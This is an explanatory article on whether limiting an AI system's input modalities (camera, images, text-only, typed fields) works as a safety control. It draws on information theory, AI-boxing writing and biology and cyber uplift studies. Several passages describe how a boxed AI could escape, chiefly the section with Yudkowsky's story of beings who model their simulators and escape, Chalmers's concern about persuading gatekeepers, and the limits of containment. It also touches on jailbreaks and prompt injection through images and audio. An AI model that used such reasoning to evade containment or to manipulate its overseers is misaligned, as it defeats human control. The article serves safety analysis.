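# Restricting input modality as a safety control for AI, and whether it works

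## What does it mean to restrict an AI system's inputs by modality?

Restricting input modality means limiting the kinds of data an AI system can take in, to limit the harm it can do or be made to do. A developer may build a system that can read text but cannot receive images. A company whose model understands speech may leave the microphone out of its product. These measures are forms of capability control, which limits what an AI system can do without changing its goals.

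The same model could run three versions of an AI assistant for people who work in a biology laboratory. The camera version streams live video of the bench to the model, so a student can hold up a flask that has turned cloudy and ask what went wrong. The typed version accepts only written questions, so the student has to notice the cloudiness, think it worth mentioning and describe it in words. The form version accepts only the temperature, the number of hours since the cells went in, and a choice of "clear", "cloudy" or "unsure" from a menu.

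The invented example resembles a real project. OpenAI (2024) announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a United States government laboratory, on how GPT-4o, which takes images and voice as well as text, might help people with physical laboratory work. Someone new to the equipment could show it to the model through a camera "instead of needing to convey the situation as a written question". Los Alamos noted that earlier experiments had used written tasks and allowed only text in and out. A year later, the laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) described nonexperts who, with an AI guiding them, learned to engineer *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin and to purify it. The laboratory concluded that AI can raise novices' skills for good purposes and bad ones. Its summary gives no separate result for the camera, so it is unclear how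 much of that help would remain if people could only type their questions.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines modalities as the kinds of data that a model or system can receive as input and produce as output, such as text, images, video and robotic actions. A modality restriction is a rule or design that keeps one or more kinds of input from reaching an AI system. The typed version, for example, accepts text but not video. The form version consists of typed fields, which are input slots that accept only a fixed kind of value, such as a number, a yes or no, or one item from a list. A menu choice is still text, so the form narrows a modality further instead of removing another one. It still belongs on the same scale because it also controls what the model can receive.

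### How text, images and sound reach a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a finite vocabulary. It looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the input, computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one to add to the text, and repeats. A photograph, which a computer stores as a grid of colour values, has no entry in that vocabulary.

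A vision-language model takes both images and text as input and answers in text. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, breaks such a model into a visual encoder, a language model and some mechanism that joins the two. The encoder turns an image into lists of numbers, usually by cutting it into small square patches and producing one list for each patch. In many models the joining mechanism is a projector, a small trained network that maps the encoder's output into the language model's own input space. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole arrangement in a line. For an image x, a question q and an answer a:

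V = E(x),  Z = P(V),  p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

Here E is the encoder, P is the projector, f is the language model, and emb(q) is the ordinary embeddings of the words in the question. The square brackets mean that the projected patches and the words form one sequence. The language model then processes the patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings".

In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, the encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring patches until 256 remain, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The projector passes on those 256 "visual tokens". The word "token" is a little misleading, because a text token must be one of the items in the vocabulary, whereas a visual token can be any list of numbers that the encoder and projector can produce. Sound can enter the same way, through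 an encoder that works on stretches of a recording.

A pipeline can instead convert everything to text first. A captioning model describes the picture, character recognition copies out any writing in it, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and the main model gets only the words. In the laboratory, the main model would receive something like "a flask of cloudy yellow liquid" in place of 256 visual tokens. If the caption leaves out a ring of mould at the neck of the flask, the main model cannot check the picture for it.

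The camera is still running in that pipeline, though, and the captioning model still receives images of the whole bench. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "system" to mean one or more models together with the other components around them. Under that definition, a system can take in images even if its main model reads only text.

### Where a restriction can sit, and who can undo it

The earliest point at which a developer can restrict modality is in the training data. A developer who trains a model on text alone leaves out whatever nobody has written down. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who do hands-on work in laboratories and in the field. They describe a nuclear physicist who handles a delicate fuel capsule by feel, and argue that a text-based model cannot have such knowledge in its training set. Video would not supply the sense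 of touch either. But people have written a great deal about what things look like, so a model trained without pictures still learns a lot about the visible world second-hand. The developer can undo the restriction by training the model further on images, and so can anyone else with enough data and computing power if the developer has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour).

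A developer can also build the restriction into the architecture by leaving out the encoder and projector, so that nothing turns a photograph into a form the language model accepts. If the weights are private, only the developer, or someone who steals them, can add the missing parts. If they are public, others can too. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues gave some vision to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, by training a projector of about 50 million parameters to connect it to an existing encoder, without changing the language model.

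A model can process images without a separate visual encoder. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied "encoder-free" models, which pass image patches through a simple projection and learn to interpret them inside the language model. At the sizes tested, these models do worse than encoder-based ones. Chen and colleagues predict, by extrapolation, that encoder-free models will catch up at around 10²² arithmetic operations of training, roughly a thousandth of their estimate for the recent flagship model Kimi K2.5. This prediction applies to the average across many kinds of material, and they expect captioning and reading text in images to require much more training. Still, an inspector would do better to check whether a model accepts image data by any route than to look for an encoder.

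Often the restriction exists only in the product interface. The model behind a text-only product may be able to process images, even though the company provides no upload button. When OpenAI announced the Los Alamos study, it was already planning to evaluate real-time voice systems that it had not yet released to the public. The company can lift this kind of restriction with a software update, and users may already be able to get around it if the same model accepts images through another product. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the arguments used in safety cases, which are structured documents arguing that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In its example of an argument from outside controls, the system is capable of serious harm, so the argument also requires assurances that nobody will modify the system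 so that it can use those capabilities and that nobody will steal the weights. A safety case that relies on a missing upload button requires the same two assurances.

One way to restrict a model's inputs to text is to convert other media into text first. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) includes this among the countermeasures to attacks through images and sound, with a captioning model that describes the input before the system processes the request. The pipeline's operator can undo the restriction by also forwarding the original file. An outsider cannot forward the file but may not need to, because a faithful transcription of a photograph passes any writing in it to the main model.

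When a system accepts only typed fields, whoever designs the application can undo the restriction. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let a model that reads untrusted material pass only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list to a model that takes actions. They keep the lists short so that no one can encode a message in them. In their online shopping example, the reading model turns each customer review into two whole numbers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance, and the acting model never sees the review. A user of the laboratory form can enter a false temperature but cannot add a field, while the designer can undo the whole restriction by adding a box for "other comments".

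### Limits on topics, outputs and tools

A modality restriction controls the form in which information reaches an AI system, whatever its subject. The typed version of the laboratory's assistant accepts questions on any topic, and whether it answers them depends on its other safeguards. A topic limit, by contrast, would make the assistant refuse all questions about dangerous pathogens, but its camera could stay on. An output limit might let the model see and hear everything but block certain answers before they reached the student. A tool limit might stop it from ordering reagents or searching the web.

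Lee, Zhu and colleagues make a similar distinction. They list "modality-limited" claims, which can concern inputs or outputs, alongside claims that a system cannot reach certain networks, use unapproved tools or send commands to machinery. They also distinguish external controls from refusals the model learned in training. A user may get around a trained refusal by rewording a request, but rewording cannot get a photograph into a model without image input.

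The phrasing of a claim also affects what evidence it needs. In one of their examples, a system is claimed to be safe "when interacting with text-only inputs" from internal sources. This sets a condition of use, so it needs evidence that somebody enforces the condition. In another, the claim is that a system "processes text only". This describes the system itself, and an inspector can check it by examining the mechanism or trying to break it. Tools complicate both claims, since a text-only model can still get some information from images if it can call a service that describes them.

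### Four aims, measured differently

The most ambitious goal of restricting modality is to reduce dangerous capability. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much using an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task. An uplift study compares people who have the system with people who have some baseline, such as the internet without AI. To measure the effect of removing camera input, a study could give some novices a version that accepts it and others a version that accepts only typed text, then compare how far each group gets with the same harmless procedure. A model's score on written biology questions would not measure this effect.

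A second reason to restrict modality is to reduce the observation of people. A camera that shows the flask also shows who is standing at the bench. Hou and colleagues asked the scientists in their study to sketch an ideal future assistant, and the designs included one that monitored an experiment and another that monitored the scientists' health. Either could use a camera. Removing the camera ends that stream of personal data, but a user can still name a colleague in a typed question, and a model may be able to identify someone from a description. The relevant measure is how often the system identifies people or infers private facts about them.

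Developers may also want to leave fewer ways to attack the model. Attacks include jailbreaking, which uses prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and prompt injection, which plants instructions in material the model reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. Some evidence suggests that added modalities are poorly guarded. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), a study of image-editing systems, found that those from the Gemini and GPT families are far more sensitive to harmful text than to harmful images, while the Qwen systems showed little sensitivity to unsafe edits of any kind. For audio, *Not the Same Protector* (2026) cites work in which exploits based on how something is spoken drew out restricted answers far more often than text alone did.

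The standard measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a model gives the harmful answer. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so researchers also need to measure its refusal threshold, which is how readily it refuses across harmless and harmful requests together. If a model gives fewer harmful answers once images are removed from its input, it may have become better at recognising harm, or it may just be refusing more requests overall.

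Containment differs from the others because the suspected adversary is the AI system itself. In *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, Mckernon and Shovelain use "input boxing" to mean containing an AI by limiting the information it can access, and "output boxing" to mean limiting what it can do or communicate. They name two sources of information to control, the system's initial conditions and its sensory input. They focus on the amount of information, whatever its form. They warn that even one low-resolution camera might pick up the vibration of nearby voices, and that a capable enough system could use it. By that standard, a text-only model with access to the whole web is hardly contained, and the laboratory form comes much closer to containment.

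A restriction can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. The typed version may keep every face in the laboratory private and still let a novice learn most of a dangerous procedure. A caption may remove a pattern that an attacker hid in the pixels but include the name on somebody's badge. The form can keep planted instructions from reaching the model, but a person with bad intentions who fills it in honestly can still get sound advice. Restrictions can also reduce safety. The scientists Hou and colleagues interviewed wanted future tools to help prevent expensive mistakes caused by inattention, but an assistant that cannot see the bench will not notice when a student reaches for the wrong bottle.

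## Why would limiting what an AI perceives limit what it can do?

The theoretical case for restricting what an AI system can perceive is that any action that has to fit the circumstances requires information about them. For example, an assistant that cannot see the lab bench cannot time a harmful instruction to the moment when a student picks up the wrong bottle. Writers on AI containment have mostly made this case in words, but control theory gives part of it a mathematical form.

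### From sealed boxes to restricted senses

AI boxing means confining a possibly dangerous AI system so that it can affect the world only through channels its operators control. Much of the discussion concerns the system's output. Knowledge (XXG)'s *AI capability control*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, describes a low-bandwidth, text-only interface as "informational containment". It would at least keep the AI from showing its human gatekeeper emotive images or a hypothetical "hypnotic pattern". Because this restricts output rather than input, a system could comply with it while watching the gatekeeper's face through a camera and choosing its words to suit what it sees.

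The 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box* examines an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions, and finds that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Each question is also an input that gives the oracle some information about the person asking it.

*The leakproof singularity* (2009) records four rules that the philosopher David Chalmers proposed in a 2009 talk on the "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence. He said developers should create the AI in a simulated world, allow no "red pills" (ways out of the simulation, after the film *The Matrix*), give it no external input, and go slowly. People could watch the simulation, but the AIs inside should not be able to tell how the watchers reacted, because they could use those reactions to work out how to persuade someone to release them.

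Chalmers later conceded that a perfectly leakproof box is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI is of no use to people who cannot observe it. He also expected a vastly superhuman system to infer something about its designers from quirks in the simulated world. He thought an AI with access to human texts could easily model much of human psychology. This is a particular problem for modality restriction because, if he was right, a text-only system may have what it needs to manipulate people without ever having seen one. Chalmers still thought that keeping information out would help with earlier, weaker systems by giving people time to study them. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, tried to formalise the proposal and offered a confinement protocol that was likewise meant only to delay the harm.

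Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides capability control into boxing, incentive methods, tripwires and "stunting", according to an EA Forum summary. Stunting means weakening the system, for example by limiting its speed, memory or access to information. A summary of the book from IEET, a technology think tank, explains boxing. An AI becomes a serious threat when it combines high intelligence with the right information and many ways to act, so limiting the kinds of information it receives and the number of actions it can perform might control the threat. Limiting the kinds of information is close to restricting modality. Mckernon and Shovelain's "input boxing" instead limits the number of bits, so one can ask how much control each bit provides.

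### How much control does an observation provide?

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on what any controller can gain from observing the system it controls. They measured uncertainty by entropy. If a system can be in various states s with probabilities p(s), its entropy in bits is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Eight switches, each equally likely to be on or off, have an entropy of 8 bits. Once they are all certain to be off, the entropy is zero. Touchette and Lloyd compared open-loop control, which acts without observing the system (a heater on a timer), with closed-loop control, which responds to what it observes (a thermostat). Their bound is

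ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(S; A)

The left side is the reduction in entropy that a closed-loop controller achieves. ΔH_open is the most that any open-loop controller could achieve. I(S; A) is the mutual information between the system's initial state S and the controller's action A, which is the number of bits by which learning the action would reduce uncertainty about the state. In the proof, the system, the controller and their surroundings form a closed whole whose total entropy stays constant. Within it, a controller can outperform one that acts without observing only by using the correlation that its observations have created between itself and the system.

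Suppose the only possible action is to flip one of eight switches, each equally likely to be on or off. A controller that cannot see the switches achieves nothing, because each switch is still equally likely to be on or off after a flip. A controller that can see three of them can turn those three off, which removes 3 bits of entropy, and it would need to see all eight to turn them all off. But if there is also a master button that turns everything off, ΔH_open rises to 8 bits and a blind controller does as well as a sighted one. Some harmful actions are like pressing the master button, such as deleting every file in a folder, which does not require a list of the files.

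*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* uses a game to show that the value of an observation can depend on earlier observations. A computer picks a random string of five binary digits and the player guesses it. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs its own string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. The best blind strategy leaves 4.94 of a possible 5 bits of entropy. Seeing one digit first reduces this to 4.85 bits, and seeing two reduces it to about 4.6. By the same method, seeing four digits still leaves 2.83 bits, and seeing the fifth removes all of it. The Touchette–Lloyd bound applies to the total, so the last bit of a set can provide more than one bit of control.

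Touchette and Lloyd's 2004 follow-up, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, restates the bound as a minimum. To reduce entropy by more than the best open-loop control could, a controller must gather at least as many bits as the extra reduction. This matters for designing a box because, if a designer could keep the controller below that minimum, it could not achieve the reduction.

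### Input boxing as an inequality

Mckernon and Shovelain build their proposal on this idea. They write I_T for the information an agent has at time T. It consists of the information in its initial conditions, which they call C, plus what it has gathered since, minus what it has used. An external action X requires some amount of information about the world, I_X. The agent cannot achieve X if

I_T < I_X

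An agent that satisfies the inequality is input boxed if X is the easiest way to escape. This condition is attractive because it doesn't depend on how intelligent the agent is. Mckernon and Shovelain assume that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning it deduces everything its information implies, and the box is still supposed to hold.

The inequality is hard to dispute, because it defines I_X as the amount of information that the action requires, but both sides are hard to quantify. Subtracting "used" information makes sense for a thermostat, whose temperature reading goes out of date once the heater has run, but a system with a memory can still remember a password after typing it. "Cannot" is also a little strong, since an agent that lacks information can guess. If it is 10 bits short, a random guess at the missing part will succeed about once in a thousand tries.

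### A short password and a million-bit message

The alignment researcher John Wentworth conjectured that a system that observes N more bits can perform at most N more bits of optimization, meaning steering the world towards a goal. He measured optimization by how much an onlooker could learn about the system's goal from the outcome. For example, a system that can bring about any one of a thousand outcomes on demand performs about 10 bits of optimization.

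Wentworth then found a counterexample. A channel transmits a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies the correct 50-bit password, which is chosen at random. Otherwise, the receiver gets zero. A sender who has not observed the password has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of guessing it, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through per use. Once the sender has observed the password, all million bits can get through, so 50 bits of observation allow a million bits of optimization.

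This does not contradict the Touchette–Lloyd bound, which limits how precisely a controller can fix an outcome, not how much damage that outcome does. Suppose the sender always wants to deliver the same message. The output is almost always zero without the password and always the message with it. There is little uncertainty about the output in either case, so the password barely changes its entropy. Similarly, a vault that is certain to stay shut has the same entropy as one that is certain to open. Touchette and Lloyd themselves noted that control requires more than limiting entropy.

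Mckernon and Shovelain reply that a password is useful only because it lets an agent gather or unlock further information, which an input box would also withhold. They argue that the usefulness of a piece of information at any given moment is limited to the information in it plus what the agent already knew.

Their point about further information does not fit Wentworth's example, because the sender acts once and observes nothing afterwards. The sender had the million bits from the start and only sends them out. The point about prior knowledge does fit, since those million bits and the 50 bits the sender observed add up to 1,000,050. But if prior knowledge counts, the strength of the box depends on how little the agent knew beforehand. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* reaches a related conclusion with a model world made of a single string of bits. There is no limit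 on how much optimization one observed bit can unlock, but the agent must also know the rules of the lock. Written out in full, those rules always contain more bits than the agent gains in optimization, but regular rules compress well. For example, an instruction to swap two whole blocks of data is only slightly longer for long blocks than for short ones.

The reply becomes even weaker if the system keeps receiving input, as any useful assistant does. Suppose an agent has ten characters of a twelve-character password and the keyboard offers 95 printable characters. That leaves 95², or 9,025, possibilities. A login page that reports only "wrong" or "right" gives the agent at most one bit per attempt, but with unlimited attempts the agent can find the other two characters. Ordinary conversation provides much more information. By Claude Shannon's estimate, English text carries roughly one bit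 per letter, so a few sentences from a user add hundreds of bits to I_T, although most of them will have nothing to do with escape.

Two measures could slow the accumulation. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, suggested restarting a system from a saved state between tasks, so that it does not carry what it learned from one to the next. Mckernon and Shovelain pass on a suggestion from their colleague Deric Cheng to delay all incoming information, perhaps by 24 hours. A delay would hamper an agent trying to exploit the stock market, where prices change by the second, but would do little about a password that is still valid the next day. So the reply to Wentworth holds for a system that starts with little knowledge and gets little or nothing afterwards, which does not describe a chatbot.

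### Why fewer bits need not mean less danger

Replacing an image with text does reduce the information available about a scene, or at least cannot increase it. This follows from the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Let S be the scene, M an image of it, and W a text that a captioning model writes from the image alone. Then

I(S; W) ≤ I(S; M)

The proof starts from the fact that the text adds nothing about the scene once someone has the image, so the image and the text together contain exactly I(S; M) bits about it. The text alone cannot contain more than the two together, so it contains at most I(S; M) bits. Given what the captioning model had learned about flasks in general, the caption "a flask of cloudy yellow liquid" cannot reveal anything about the laboratory flask that was not in the photograph.

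The inequality holds only if the captioning model works from the image alone. If the model also reads the laboratory's booking sheet, it can add the name of whoever is using the bench, and the caption may then contain more information about the scene than the photograph does. The inequality also doesn't account for how easy information is to use, so a caption can make a fact easier for a model to act on even though the fact was already in the pixels.

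Less information is also not necessarily less dangerous. A one-megapixel colour frame stores three 8-bit values for each of a million pixels, so it can hold up to 24 million bits, though a typical photograph contains much less information because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A password of 12 characters, picked at random from 95, contains 12 × log₂ 95, or about 79 bits, so 24 million bits could hold about 300,000 such passwords.

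Suppose someone has written a password on a note and stuck it to the laboratory's incubator. A camera frame that includes the note holds 24 million bits, most of them showing wall, glassware and bench. A caption could discard 99.999 per cent of that capacity and still have 240 bits left, enough to copy the password three times. A frame showing only blank wall would give an attacker almost nothing, even at the full 24 million bits. The protection therefore depends on whether the restriction blocks the information that a harmful action needs, rather than on how many bits it removes.

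Mckernon and Shovelain suggest that hazardous information is probably a small part of all information, so a designer might withhold only that part. This would be far more practical than withholding all input, but, as they say, it gives up the guarantee that withholding everything provides. The designer would have to know in advance which facts are hazardous, and a clever enough system might infer those facts from harmless ones. The same problem affects modality restriction, which sorts information by format. A password is equally useful to an attacker as pixels, speech or typed characters. A yes-or-no field limits the number of bits much more tightly, but it doesn't limit what the one bit controls.

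### How much could a system infer from a few frames?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a short story to argue against estimating what an AI could learn from an input by asking what a person would learn from it. In a world where the average person is about as clever as today's most gifted, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern, one star per second, with each change conveying one bit. The sequence stops after 4,194,304 bits, about a month and a half later, and scientists spend years studying it. They come to suspect that the bits form a picture projected from a world with five dimensions. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and people work out the physics of that world and then the psychology of its inhabitants, who turn out to be running humanity as a simulation. The humans persuade these beings to give them internet access and use it to escape into the outer world, where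 only about three days have passed since the first signal.

The first message is less than a fifth the size of an uncompressed megapixel frame and arrives at one bit per second, yet its recipients still recover a picture from it. Removing a camera slows the delivery of images, but a channel with no apparent connection to vision can still carry an image if somebody encodes one.

Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, by a computational physicist, argues that this is wrong or at least misleading if the system has no information beyond those three frames. A rough calculation supports the physicist. For an apple falling one metre, general relativity's corrections to Newton's prediction are around 10⁻¹⁶ metres,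 less than the width of an atomic nucleus, and no webcam could register that. The frames therefore contain practically no evidence for one theory over the other.

Yudkowsky claimed only that the system would consider general relativity, not that it would prefer it. In that case, the idea comes from the system's existing set of possible theories, and the apple contributes very little. This fits his own account of the limits of inference. Each new bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and a bit uncorrelated with a fact reveals nothing about it. The story is fiction and provides no measurements, but it does give a reason not to set an information budget by what a human would notice. It also shows how much inference depends on prior knowledge.

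### What the system already knows

Input boxing can offer a guarantee only if C, the information in the agent's initial conditions, is small or at least known. Drexler's proposal was meant to meet this condition. A developer would first use a capable AI to produce the most compact system that could still learn, stripped of vocabulary, history and other facts about the world. The developer would then teach this system only what its job required, controlling every input, which Drexler calls "knowledge metering". The result might be a superb aircraft designer with no knowledge of language or politics.

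Drexler's argument depends on the difference between what a system can work out and what it has to be told. A system can derive mathematics by reasoning alone, but not a vocabulary, because nothing in logic determines whether people speak English or Chinese. If the developer leaves such facts out and keeps them out, the system cannot recover them, however intelligent it is. But Drexler warns that if a system is given samples of informal knowledge about the world, the extent of what it could infer "may be extraordinarily hard to judge".

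Developers build today's language models in almost the opposite way, starting by training them on much of the internet, including dictionaries, textbooks, software manuals and records of how people persuade and deceive one another. At 16 bits each, the 743 billion parameters of the text-only model GLM-5.2 take up about 12 trillion bits, as much as half a million uncompressed megapixel frames. This figure measures storage, and nobody knows how much of it consists of usable facts, but it shows why C is not small. If some harmful action requires a few thousand bits of general knowledge, the model may well have them before it receives any input.

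A model with a large C can still lack the facts an action requires. A random password created this morning is not in last year's training data, so the model's trillions of bits do not help it guess the missing 79. Counting I_T would put the model far above the threshold for opening the account, even though it has none of the particular bits required. The count can therefore overstate or understate danger, and it is more useful to ask which facts an action depends on and where the system could get them. Restricting perception can withhold facts that are recent, local and unwritten, such as who is in the room or which bottle is on the left, but not general knowledge the model acquired in training.

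It has the most effect where such facts keep changing. Touchette and Lloyd worked through an example with the logistic map, a simple formula in which each value produces the next:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

For some values of r the sequence is chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting value soon becomes a large one. At r = 4, the uncertainty doubles on average with each step, a loss of one bit. A controller that knows x to 20 binary digits and then stops observing will lose track of it after about 20 steps, no matter how clever it is or how well it understands the formula. To hold such a system in place, a controller must keep taking in information at least as fast as the system generates uncertainty.

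Catching a falling glass or steering a drone through a crowd requires constantly updated information, unlike opening an account with a password. Taking away a live video stream could make a large difference to these tasks, unless other sensors supply much the same information. But a cell culture changes over hours, so a student's typed reports could keep an assistant without a camera up to date.

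## Do text-only models give less help with biological and cyber attacks?

A model that receives only text can outscore human experts on written tests of practical virology. Those results don't show whether it would help an attacker less than the same model with image input. The main studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, or one model with another, but none compares the same model with and without image input while keeping everything else the same.

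### Virology questions with and without pictures

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio produces the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to troubleshoot laboratory experiments with viruses. It covers methods that could be used for good or harm but leaves out overtly hazardous material. Each question usually comes with four to ten statements, and a model scores only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A random guess succeeds about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten, so even a modest score reflects knowledge.

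Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model, Beam, with 12 other open models on the 107 test questions that don't require images. Experts had scored 21.1% on these questions, and Beam scored 52%. GLM-5.2 had the highest score, 56.4%, beating the experts by a wide margin despite having no built-in vision. Reflection AI left out the other 172 questions, about 62% of the full test, which require images.

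SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the full test, pictures included, and got 52.0%. The match with Beam's 52% is a coincidence and doesn't show that images make no difference. SecureBio used an earlier edition with 322 questions, while Reflection used part of a later one with 279. The two models also differ in ways unrelated to vision, since GPT-5.5 did better than Beam on two SecureBio tests that contain no pictures. It scored 56.2% against Beam's 48.5% in molecular biology, and 53.2% against 37.9% on research problems that very few specialists can answer.

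Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the missing questions. If GLM-5.2 got all 172 picture questions wrong, its score on the full test would be

0.564 × 107 / 279 ≈ 22%

To reach 52% overall, a text-only model would have to answer about 49% of the picture questions correctly without seeing the pictures. It would probably get some of them right, since models can often work out an answer from the wording of the question. A blind control, which gives the model the questions without the images, would measure how many.

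The same control would show how much image input helps a model that accepts it. GPT-5.5 would answer the 172 questions twice, once with the pictures and once without. Comparing its scores on the picture questions and the text questions would not isolate that effect, because one set may be harder than the other.

### Biology at a keyboard

A novice may fail to get information that a model can provide. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long coding task under one of these two conditions. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had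 up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers.

Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the percentages is closer to 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, and experts without AI scored 22.2%. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. AI gave no clear benefit on a long virology design task (53.4% with AI, 58.2% without), possibly because the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper.

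So novices gained a great deal, but it is unclear whether they used text alone. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether participants could give the models images. Several of the benchmarks they drew on contain pictures, and participants received each question as a PDF, so they may have given figures directly to the model or had to describe them. One person working without AI reported that a diagram had helped more than anything they read, but restricting a model's inputs does not stop its user from looking at diagrams.

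The coding tasks give a better idea of what can be done with text, because a DNA sequence is already a string of letters. On a task that involved dividing a sequence into shorter pieces for later assembly, novices with AI scored 77.8% and those without it 16.7%. Reflection AI gave models the same kind of task with a programming language and a command line but no human help. GLM-5.2 succeeded on every attempt, and Beam on 23 of the 28 it completed. These results show that a model without vision can do this kind of design work from start to finish, although Reflection notes that passing the automatic checks does not prove that the pieces would assemble in a laboratory.

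A text-only model may even be able to do some physical lab work through a robot. According to SecureBio, the same benchmark includes a task in which the model writes code for a robot that moves liquids between containers. The model can write this code without seeing the bench, provided that somebody has put everything in the positions the code specifies.

### Terminals and screenshots

Breaking into a computer is more like the DNA task than like bench work, because source code, error messages, activity logs and the replies machines send each other are mostly text already. A text-only model can receive all of this through a terminal, where a user types commands and reads the results. Screenshots help when information appears only on the screen, for example in a remote desktop session, a program with no command line, or a picture puzzle meant to keep bots out. Even then, many programs expose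 their buttons and labels as text for blind people's screen readers.

Taking away screenshots would therefore probably hinder a capable attacker fairly little, at least against servers and software. This conclusion is inferred from the nature of the work rather than measured. The effect would also depend on the target, and could be much larger for an attack through someone's graphical office software than for one on a web server.

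Published risk ratings do not supply the missing evidence. Reflection AI trained Beam specifically for coding and terminal use, and rated its effect on offensive hacking as "Limited". Under the company's framework, "Limited" means no material shift compared with similar open-weight models, so Beam would receive the same rating even if all those models were equally dangerous. The rating therefore does not measure in absolute terms what a model can do through a terminal, or distinguish that from what it can do with screenshots.

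A useful test would have the same agent attempt the same practice break-ins, on machines set up for the purpose, with a terminal only, with a terminal and screenshots, and with screenshots only. The terminal-only result would show how much capability survives the restriction. If the agent did badly with screenshots only, it would probably be getting most of its ability from text. Adding screenshots could even hurt performance if the agent started clicking through menus when a typed command would have been quicker.

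### Eight weeks at the bench

Images should matter most in laboratory work, since much of it consists of looking at and handling things. Laboratory work is also where test scores are least informative. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recalls that by early 2025 the model o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to run successful experiments.

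Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used a virus that does not cause disease and kept the steps separate so that completing them could not produce anything dangerous.

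Participants received goals but no protocols. They had to find out what to do, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Both groups could watch YouTube and search for images. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

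The main measure was completing all three core tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production). Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). So few people finished that the comparison is weak. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

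The AI group did better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of it got through 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

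The trial did not restrict modality, but its results are still relevant to modality restriction. Everyone in the AI group could send images, so any help they got came from models that accept images. Removing image input can hardly take away more than that total help, unless the written advice made participants do worse and the images made up for it. On the main measure, the trial found no detectable help. However, it used mid-2025 models, and models have improved so much since then that the total may now be considerably larger.

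### What the uploaded photographs can tell us

About 60% of the AI group in the trial uploaded images. Hong and colleagues checked whether people who uploaded more images were more likely to succeed at cell culture, and found an odds ratio of 0.95 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.52). That is very close to 1, which would mean that the odds of success were the same however many images someone uploaded.

The trial randomly assigned who got AI, but participants chose whether to take photographs, so its evidence on images is observational. The people who sent many pictures may have differed from the rest in other ways, and this result therefore doesn't establish that images don't help.

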